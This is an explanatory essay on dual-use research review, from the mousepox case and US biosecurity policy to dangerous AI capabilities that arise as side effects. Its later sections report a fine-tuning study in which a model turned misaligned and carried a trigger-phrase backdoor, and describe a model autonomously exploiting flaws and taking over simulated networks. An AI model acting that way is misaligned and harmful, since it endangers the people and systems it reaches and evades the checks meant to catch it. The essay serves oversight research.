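# Catching dangerous capabilities that appear as side effects of well-meant AI research

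## What dual-use review is and where it came from

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also help someone cause harm. Dual-use review checks for that danger, mostly before the work begins. It involves the scientists who propose the research, their institutions, the agencies that fund it and the journals that publish it. It developed in the life sciences in the 2000s, and the case freshest in its founders' minds was a mousepox experiment that Australian scientists published in February 2001.

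### The mousepox experiment

Australia has a mouse plague about every four years, and each one costs the grain industry about $75 million, as Jon Cohen's *Designer Bugs* (2002) reported. Ron Jackson, a virologist in Canberra, and Ian Ramshaw, an immunologist, were trying to make a contraceptive that would spread from mouse to mouse. They chose to carry it in the mousepox virus, which cannot harm people but is closely related to smallpox.

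An early version sterilized most of the females in one strain of mouse and failed in two others. In January 1998 the team tried a modified virus on one of the strains where it had failed. Mice of this strain could survive even the most lethal mousepox then known, so Jackson had no reason to expect serious illness, but the mice died. Later that year he tested the virus on mice already vaccinated against mousepox, and it killed many of those too. When Ramshaw heard, he asked what they had created.

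The worry was that a smallpox virus that behaved like the new mousepox might get past vaccination. The World Health Organization had eradicated smallpox and routine vaccination had stopped, so mass vaccination would be the main defence if anyone released the virus again. *New Scientist* ran the story in January 2001 as *Killer virus*. It quoted Ken Alibek, once second-in-command of the civilian branch of the Soviet germ-warfare programme, who thought the work was a good demonstration of how to make smallpox more virulent. Heavy media coverage followed, and in Cohen's view it distorted many of the details.

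Jackson and Ramshaw had been unsure whether to publish. They consulted colleagues and sent the paper to the *Journal of Virology* in July 2000, where neither the reviewers nor the editors raised any concern about misuse. Critics later called it a road map for terrorists. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), the Australian government thought publishing was safer, largely because another group might make the same sort of change to a contagious virus without considering the consequences. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist who had led a study of engineered pathogens for the US government, told Cohen that he was "enormously relieved that someone did this". Until then people had dismissed his warnings as futuristic.

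The result may have been less surprising than the usual account suggests. A committee of scientists reviewed the case in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink. Other groups had already published similar findings on related viruses, and the committee concluded that the added virulence "could have been predicted". Only the deaths of vaccinated mice struck its members as "somewhat surprising". Yet they saw "no obvious reason not to undertake" the research.

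Together, the committee's judgements imply that a reviewer who knew the neighbouring literature might have asked the right question in advance, but would probably still have let the work go ahead. The committee also had the benefit of hindsight, since the papers that pointed to a result are much easier to find once the result is known. *Unintended Experimental Results in Transgenic Research*, a Federation of American Scientists teaching page on the case, makes a more modest point that is harder to dispute. Scientists run thousands of genetic-modification experiments a year, so some will produce unexpected results that could be misused, and nobody can say beforehand which ones.

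### From "dual-use" to "of concern"

The phrase "dual use" comes from arms control, where it described technology with both civilian and military applications. Nuclear physics was the classic example. Biologists were less familiar with the idea. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and by the 2000s few American biologists knew much about that history or had dealt with the security agencies. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed made people more worried about the misuse of biology. Some scientists also feared that if they did not start discussing controls themselves, somebody else would impose harsher ones.

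In biology, though, the dual-use label covers almost everything. Most experiments on dangerous bacteria and viruses aim to learn what makes them dangerous, because researchers need that knowledge to develop vaccines and drugs. The same knowledge could in principle help someone make a weapon. Sending all such work to a committee would overwhelm it without helping it decide which projects deserved its time.

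The Fink report dealt with this by naming seven kinds of experiment that warranted discussion. In the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, to give the report the name of its parent body, an "experiment of concern" is one that would:

1. demonstrate how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
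4. make a pathogen more transmissible;
5. alter the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
6. enable an agent to evade diagnosis or detection;
7. enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee had found that no national or international body had the authority or the responsibility to weigh a project's potential for misuse before it started. It did not ban the work on its list, and proposed to fill the gap mainly with self-governance. Biosafety committees at some 400 institutions, which already reviewed genetic engineering for the risk of accidents, would also consider misuse. The list covered only microbes, and the committee that wrote it expected that others would have to widen it.

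The mousepox experiment belongs under the first and third headings because of its outcome. But the list describes what an experiment *would* do, and Jackson, who was planning a mouse contraceptive, could probably have read all seven items and decided in good faith that none applied. The committee partly allowed for this, because it wanted informed people to discuss such experiments before they began or, if the work was already done, before anyone published it in full detail.

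It also asked for a standing advisory board, and by 2005 the government had created one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board produced the definition that shaped US policy for almost two decades. Brian Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, traces how the board reached that definition. The board kept "dual-use research" as the general term but, since nearly all science fell under it, added a narrower one, "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), for research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could misapply directly to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel.

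Two phrases narrow the board's definition. "Reasonably anticipated" excludes dangers that are far-fetched or that a competent person had no grounds to expect. "Directly misapplied" excludes knowledge that would need a great deal of further work before it could hurt anyone. A better way of reading genes, for example, helps a weapon-maker only in the way it helps every other biologist.

Both phrases leave the hard part to judgement. "Reasonably anticipated" does not specify by whom. A specialist in pox viruses and a specialist in pest control might assess the same proposal differently, and the argument over mousepox is largely about which of them to ask. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) observed that scientists can in principle identify such research before it starts or partway through, when they come across "an unusual finding". The definition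 can therefore cover an unexpected result, provided that somebody in the laboratory stops and applies it again.

### Who takes part

Each project has a principal investigator, the scientist who leads it and is responsible for it. Under the current US policy, investigators who want federal money must sign an attestation, a written statement of whether their project falls under the rules. If it might, they assess the risks with an institutional review entity, a committee at their university or company. The funder, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then decides whether to fund the project.

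A government board may sit above the funder, and these boards serve quite different purposes. The NSABB gives advice and has no legal power to stop a publication. The review body that the 2026 policy creates examines individual proposals and makes a recommendation to the funder. The journal comes last, and its editors and reviewers see the work only when it is finished. By then, as the Fink committee pointed out, much of it may have spread through conferences and conversations with colleagues.

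The funder and the board therefore review mainly a plan, and the journal reviews the result months or years later. Surprises appear between those two points, when oversight is left almost entirely to the investigator and the laboratory.

### Two decades of US policy

What sends a project to review at all is its trigger, the rule that marks out the research a policy covers. The term is the one that Gerald Epstein (2025) uses in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, a history of the American rules up to 2024. The main dates are these:

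- March 2012: the government issues its first DURC policy, for the agencies that fund research, amid a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu.
- September 2014: a companion policy gives universities and other funded institutions their own duties of oversight.
- 2017: the White House, and then the health department, set out how to review research on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic.
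- May 2024: a single policy brings DURC and potential pandemic pathogens together.
- 5 May 2025: Executive Order 14292 calls for that policy's revision or replacement.
- July 2026: a new policy replaces the whole DURC system and bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research.

The May 2025 order came one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, when institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order allowed 120 days for a replacement, but the White House took more than a year. ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, dates the approval to 20 July 2026 in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk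 Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the release to 28 July. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees, so most of the new system has no track record yet.

Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, gives an organism new or enhanced properties, and most of it threatens nobody. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds the word "dangerous" for work on biological agents if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes overlap heavily with Fink's seven. "Seeks" concerns the investigator's purpose and "substantial risk" concerns foresight, much like the 2007 definition. "Achieves" requires neither, so an experiment that produces one of the outcomes by accident can fall under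 the prohibition from that moment, and the policy has a category for "unanticipated" dangerous research. On paper, this closes the gap that mousepox exposed, but it still depends on someone in the laboratory recognizing what they have made.

### Results that nobody anticipated

Dual-use review mostly involves reading a research plan, imagining what could come of it and asking for changes. This is harder for artificial intelligence because a plan to train a model is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Developers run a very large program over huge quantities of data and adjust it until it performs well, rather than programming each ability individually. They learn much of what the model can do by trying it afterwards.

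The 2026 policy mostly leaves such work alone. Its prohibition doesn't cover purely computational (*in silico*) research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of "entities of concern". The policy does apply when somebody proposes to make a dangerous organism that came out of that research. In 2017 the National Academies' committee had already named computational modelling as an area where the DURC definition missed security concerns. For now the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor where AI and biology overlap. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) compares this choice with the administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025, which warned that AI could open new ways for malicious people to make pathogens.

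AI developers use their own term, "dangerous capability", for something an AI system can do that would substantially help someone cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the people who repair programs and the people who break into them. A capability can meet this definition even if nobody foresaw it. Reviewers can judge whether a project is DURC from its proposal, but finding out whether an AI system has a dangerous capability requires testing the system once it exists.

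Such a test is called a capability evaluation. Testers give the model a dangerous task, or a harmless one that requires the same skills, and score the result, often against a human expert's performance. Many developers publish a safety framework that lists the capabilities they test for and the thresholds at which they have committed to adding safeguards. The main advantage of an evaluation over reading proposals is that it can, in principle, reveal capabilities that no reviewer of the original plan would have thought of.

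Testing still depends on anticipation, however, because someone has to suspect a danger before they can write a test for it. A model that fails the test may lack the ability or may only have needed better instructions. The mousepox team was lucky that dead mice are hard to overlook. An ability that nobody has asked a model to use leaves no such evidence. The question for AI is then what review can do about a capability that was not in the research plan and that no test covered, and who would be in a position to notice it first.

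## How well-meant AI projects have produced dangerous capabilities

AI projects with good aims have produced dangerous capabilities in at least two ways. First, a tool built to help people avoid a harm can be almost as useful for causing it. The best-documented example is a drug-design program whose danger a careful reader of the plan could have spotted. Second, when a developer improves a general-purpose model, a dangerous skill can improve along with the model's other skills. The best-documented example is the hacking ability of a 2026 language model, and nobody could have predicted from the training plan how strong that ability would be.

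### A drug-design program that could also design poisons

In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, to give a talk on how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases, and its program, MegaSyn, generates new molecules that might work as drugs. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to test whether it could generate poisons. It produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

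Ekins, Urbina and two co-authors published a commentary on the exercise in 2022. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes what they wrote about misuse: "The thought had never previously struck us". Even the company's work on Ebola and neurotoxins had not led them to consider it. They added that people in drug discovery "are not trained to consider it" and that machine-learning research does not require them to. Urbina told Chemistry World that they had looked for guidance on using machine learning ethically in chemistry and found none. By contrast, he said, some papers on new language models spent more than a page on misuse.

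The list of molecules came from a deliberate experiment, but nobody had intended to create the capability behind it. Software that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but the same predictions would help someone looking for a poison. The software could have been used this way ever since it first worked. Urbina found the exercise "a little surreal" because it was so close to the company's ordinary business.

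It is harder to tell how dangerous the capability was, because the 40,000 molecules were only predictions. The team did not make any of them or check whether a chemist could. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought it premature to regulate on this evidence. Elana Fertig, a computational cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, replied in effect that speed alone could help a weapon-maker. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, seems right to conclude more narrowly that the case shows how easily someone can redirect such a tool, but not whether any particular molecule is as toxic as the software predicted.

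A reviewer could have exposed the problem at any time by asking what the program would do for someone who wanted the opposite of what its developers wanted. The mousepox team learned what it had made only when its mice died, but here the answer followed from the program's purpose. However, asking this would also flag a great deal of harmless work, because almost any program that predicts harm well could help someone look for ways to cause it. Knowing that a program could be misused also doesn't show how much practical help it would give.

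### A hacking skill that came with better programming

Anthropic, a US developer, announced the general-purpose language model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, its security researchers reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

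They wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to carry on with a long task unaided). They said the same improvements also made the model better at repairing flaws.

This account is plausible. Finding and exploiting a flaw mostly involves reading unfamiliar code closely, guessing where it might fail, running it and trying again, and training a model to be an excellent programmer develops all of these skills. But the public has only the company's word for what went into the training, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out training that encouraged these capabilities indirectly.

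An earlier Anthropic post, *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), also described Claude's hacking skills up to then as "byproducts of developing generally useful AI assistants", but said the company no longer wanted to rely on byproducts to equip defenders. A small team had worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, better at finding and patching flaws, while deliberately avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware. If later models built on that work, Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was partly intended, while its ability to exploit them was more plausibly a side effect.

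Hacking was already a known danger, and both Anthropic and the British government had tested Anthropic's models for it for several years. The size of the change was a surprise, though, and people outside the company were slow to learn of it. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best public model, was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff already had a model to which it did not apply, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the tests on Mythos Preview, says internal use began on 24 February, after a short internal review. The company later limited the model's release to selected partners because of what its testers had found.

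### How big the change was

The clearest comparison uses flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic had tested its own product, and some sceptics accused it of exaggerating. Two academic benchmarks published in the following weeks helped to settle the dispute. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both, and the academics behind ExploitBench checked its transcripts. The ExploitGym runs had some standard protections switched off, so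 real targets would be harder to exploit.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tracked AI hacking since 2023. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take full control of "The Last Ones", a simulated company network the institute built. Doing so requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours.

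| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitBench: full control of the target program | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitGym: successful use of the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 | Cheng and colleagues |
| "The Last Ones": average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 | AI Security Institute |
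| "The Last Ones": full takeovers | none | 3 of 10 attempts | AI Security Institute |

The simulated network was an easy target in several respects. The testers gave the model a foothold inside it, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but declined to say whether it could attack a well-defended one.

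It then received a newer version of the same model, which took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute, reports these results and concludes that later versions of one model can change an assessment of AI capabilities as much as a new release. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, also took over "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so the skill was not limited to one company's methods.

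In June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* by Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, assembled the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic's announcement had treated as one. For one of these skills, exploiting flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

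The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a search on that scale might have found many of the same flaws with older models. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the practical gain came more from fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

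According to its post of the previous autumn, Anthropic had tried to make its models better at finding flaws and had avoided training them in advanced exploitation. Yet Epoch AI found that the clear jump was in exploitation. This is only one case, and earlier models may have left less room for improvement in finding flaws. Still, it suggests that a developer cannot keep a dangerous skill weak just by not training for it, if the skill draws on abilities that the developer wants for other reasons.

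### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how well anyone can predict a new model's abilities. That year, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, described how a language model's loss, its overall error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers can forecast loss well enough to justify spending large sums on a training run, but individual abilities did not seem to follow any such curve. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

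In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, also from 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues named the phenomenon. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous skills emerge this way, testing a small model gives no assurance that the next larger one lacks them.

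Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability *p*, and an *n*-symbol answer earns credit only when every symbol is right, the model's chance of earning credit is roughly *pⁿ*. As the model steadily improves on each symbol, its score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply. For a ten-symbol answer, a model that is right 70% of the time on each symbol scores about 3%. At 80% it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%.

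Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gave partial credit, and the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on a large public collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

Their reply removes much of the mystery but less of the danger. An exploit that almost works does no harm, so for serious harm the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. In "The Last Ones", the average number of completed steps rose from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview, a sizeable but unremarkable increase, while full takeovers went from none to three in ten attempts. Testers who tracked only takeovers would have missed the models getting closer, which is a good reason to record near misses as well. However, a trend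 that looks smooth in hindsight may still have been hard to predict.

Recent attempts to extend such curves have a mixed record. The AI Security Institute measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and the institute couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a one-off. It was also running out of hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

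Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its own index of general ability. Progress had sped up in the period before Mythos Preview by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model the analysts took as the turning point. Few existing benchmarks were hard enough to place the new model precisely. The company attributed the speedup to specific advances by its human researchers. It considered the details too sensitive to publish, though it shared more of them with external reviewers. Forecasters who rely on public information cannot account for unpublished advances.

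*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a boundary near the top of what models with a given amount of computing power achieve after post-training (the further training that follows the main run), rather than a single score. It does so because forecasts of performance on particular tasks are much noisier than forecasts of loss. One reason is that post-training often brings out latent abilities, so two models built with similar amounts of computing power can perform very differently. A boundary seems closer to what a safety reviewer needs, since the worry is how capable skilled people could make a model, but each boundary still applies only to a chosen task.

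The most precise forecasts so far come from very small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines when models acquire "induction", the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the same text. The researchers trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting state. An existing formula predicted the same time for all 30, so the researchers instead tracked an internal component that must form before induction and lets the model look back at the previous word or symbol. The time when this component formed predicted the order in which the models acquired induction almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977). It typically formed about 15% of the training run before induction appeared.

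They then fixed their rule in advance and tested it on two new set-ups. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs on one and 9 of 10 on the other. They also tried to trigger false alarms by using an artificial language in which the component was useful for other reasons. The component formed in all 10 runs where induction could not develop, so relying on it alone gave a false alarm every time. A stricter rule that combined signals gave none.

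This forecast was made before the ability appeared, and it shows that an ability that appears abruptly can still give warning. But the study covers only small models and abilities whose internal precursors researchers have already identified. Hacking draws on many skills at once, and an ability that no one has named has no known precursor to watch for.

### When the behaviour changes instead

In a 2025 experiment reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were "misaligned", meaning hostile to human interests. Some recommended that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave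 harmful advice. The original model gave almost no such answers. This effect is distinct from emergent abilities, though people sometimes group the two together because their names are alike.

The broad change did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. In another version, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present, and it then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase appeared. An ordinary safety test without the phrase would have missed the problem. The researchers could not fully explain these results.

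The extra training changed the model's disposition, or what it tends to do. Nothing in the experiment required a new capability. GPT-4o could already write flawed code and unpleasant prose, and after the training it produced the prose without anyone asking. A capability evaluation might therefore give the same score before and after. To find the change, researchers need to give the model ordinary requests and see how it responds.

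MegaSyn posed no danger from its disposition, because a person had to decide to look for poisons. When a model acts on its own for hours, the dangers from its capabilities and its disposition make each other worse. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-behaved model it had trained by almost every measure, but warned in the same document that the model's rare lapses could be very concerning because it was so good at hacking.

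## Deciding which projects need review

Dangerous projects go ahead without review if the trigger for review is too narrow, and reviewers spend their time on harmless projects if it is too broad. The US government has tried four main designs for this trigger since 2012, moving from naming dangerous organisms towards describing dangerous outcomes. That shift matters for side effects because an accident can happen in an organism that nobody thought to name.

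### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) covered projects that met two conditions. The project had to involve at least one of 15 agents or toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus, both smallpox viruses and highly pathogenic bird flu. It also had to have one of seven effects, aim at one, or be "reasonably anticipated" to have one:

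1. making the agent or toxin more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness, "without clinical or agricultural justification";
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making a host population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent on the list.

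If a project met both conditions, the funding agency judged whether it also fitted the definition of dual-use research of concern. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* explains that the 2014 policy for universities and other institutions used the same lists.

Fifteen agents and seven effects give 105 combinations, and a biosafety officer could probably tell in a few minutes whether most projects fall within them. But projects outside those combinations escape review. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* compares the method to searching under a lamppost and cites Zika, which emerged as a pandemic threat that experts had barely anticipated. It adds that lists may even reduce security by hindering research on the listed agents while other dangerous ones get little attention.

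A list also needs constant updating. In February 2013 the US health department issued special rules for experiments that might make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. That spring Chinese authorities reported deaths from a different bird flu, H7N9, which raised the same worry. The department extended its rules to H7N9 in August (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Officials could make that correction because H7N9 was already killing people, but they might get no such warning before a laboratory accident involving an obscure virus.

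### Judging the product

In May 2016 the NSABB, the U.S. government's biosecurity advisory board, proposed looking instead at the pathogen a project was likely to create, whatever organism the project began with. The White House adopted most of this in the *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), which defined a "potential pandemic pathogen" as one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death in them. If a researcher produced such a pathogen by making an organism more transmissible or more virulent, it counted as "enhanced" and the project needed review.

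Epstein regards this as a significant advance because it was the first American trigger to define the research by its risk. But it was much narrower than the 2012 rules, which stayed in force. It covered only pandemics in humans, so a virus that could wipe out a country's cattle did not qualify. The pathogen also had to be both "highly transmissible" and "highly virulent". COVID-19 showed that the second requirement was too strict, because the virus devastated the world while being, in Epstein's words, "only modestly virulent". In 2023 the NSABB recommended lowering both requirements to "moderately or highly".

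For accidents, the most serious gap came from a change the White House made to the board's proposal. The NSABB had said that disease surveillance and vaccine production would not usually need extra review, but that any study producing a pathogen with both properties would. Under the 2017 guidance, however, pathogens modified in the course of such work did not count as "enhanced". A vaccine developer who tried to make a virus grow faster and accidentally made it more dangerous would therefore not have triggered extra review. The exemption depended on the purpose of the work, which is a poor guide to its side effects. The NSABB later recommended removing it, and the government did so in 2024.

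### Can anyone anticipate a result?

The 2012 list and the NSABB's product test both relied on what a project was "reasonably anticipated" to produce. Some researchers objected that such predictions were impossible in principle. They argued that nobody can know the properties of a new pathogen before making it, and that the experiment would be unnecessary if they could.

Epstein replies that any policy meant to prevent harm from an experiment has to look ahead, because it makes no sense to finish the work to find out whether anyone should have started it. He writes that the only alternative to reasonably anticipating the result is to "unreasonably anticipate" it.

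Epstein seems right that advance review needs forecasts, and scientists make them all the time. Grant applicants normally explain what they expect to find and why. The objection depends on reading "anticipate" as "know". But Epstein's reply works best for results that somebody has in mind, and it helps little with those that nobody was looking for.

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) finally defined "reasonably anticipated". An outcome meets the definition if people with relevant scientific expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely. This partly settles whose judgement counts, but the definition gives no numerical threshold, and two relevant experts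 could still disagree.

Excluding very unlikely outcomes is sensible for any one project, but small risks add up across many. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 5,000 experiments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous surprise. Experts could fairly call a dangerous surprise highly unlikely in each case, but the expected number is five, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Setting the review threshold low enough to catch those five in advance would mean reviewing all 5,000 experiments.

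A trigger can address this by also covering results that have already happened. The 2012 policy used the word "produces", and the 2024 policy covered research that "does result" in a listed outcome. Such wording can bring a project under review once somebody notices an unexpected result, but it cannot prevent that result.

### The two categories of 2024

The 2024 policy combined the list and the product test in one document. Category 1 expanded the 2012 scheme from 15 agents to all the "select agents" that American law already regulated, plus most other microbes that laboratories must handle under high containment. It also raised the number of listed effects from seven to nine. A project fell into Category 1 only if the funder or institution also judged that someone could misuse its results "with no, or only minor, modification".

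Category 2 covered pathogens that could cause a human pandemic, and projects in it faced an extra layer of review. The U.S. government lowered the severity requirement for this category to "moderate to severe disease" and dropped the exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work. It noted that such work would not usually fall into Category 2, but told researchers to watch for unexpected results that did.

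Epstein found two gaps in Category 2. One was that the text applied to "any pathogen" that a project would modify into a pandemic threat, so it would not cover a project that began with a microbe that caused no disease. He proposed changing "pathogen" to "microorganism".

This looks like a drafting mistake, since the policy elsewhere defined an enhanced pathogen "regardless of its progenitor agent". Category 1 did not reliably fill the gap. Its nine effects included making a harmless microbe virulent, but only in a project that also involved a listed agent. Moving a gene into a harmless bacterium would presumably have counted if the gene came from a listed bacterium, but not if it came from an unlisted one.

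The other gap was that the policy did not cover pathogens designed from scratch, only modified pathogens and the re-creation of extinct ones. Epstein thought such pathogens might come from future AI design tools or from research on "mirror" organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, and which immune systems might therefore fail to recognize. He thought neither was likely soon, but suggested adding "novel" before "eradicated or extinct" in the policy.

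AI design has since moved closer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two AI models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked. However, the researchers had started from a known virus, and another group found that Evo 2 produced working genomes only close to known sequences. A reviewer could reasonably call the sixteen viruses modifications of an existing organism. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory, so for now the second gap matters less than the first.

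### The risk-based test of July 2026

The U.S. Government describes its July 2026 policy as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The policy keeps the seven effects from the 2012 policy almost word for word but removes the list of 15 agents. It applies to any biological agent, meaning any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants, food supplies or the environment. It also drops the exception for research that weakens immunity but has a "clinical or agricultural justification".

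Instead of using the agent list, the policy covers only research that could have "significant negative societal consequences". Without this requirement, it would cover a large part of microbiology. The policy defines these consequences as substantial damage to at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and the loss of trade in an important farm commodity. The damage can also come from an "information hazard", knowledge that could cause harm if it spread.

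The funding ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes. A wider category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, includes projects that "could potentially" lead to one of those outcomes, with the same possible consequences. An outside body must review these projects before an agency can fund them.

The policy keeps the phrase "non-trivial likelihood" from 2024, but now uses it to define what it means for research to "have the potential" for an outcome. It does not separately define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates a forbidden project from one that needs review. Two committees could agree that a project had a one in ten chance of causing an accident and still disagree about whether it was forbidden or needed review.

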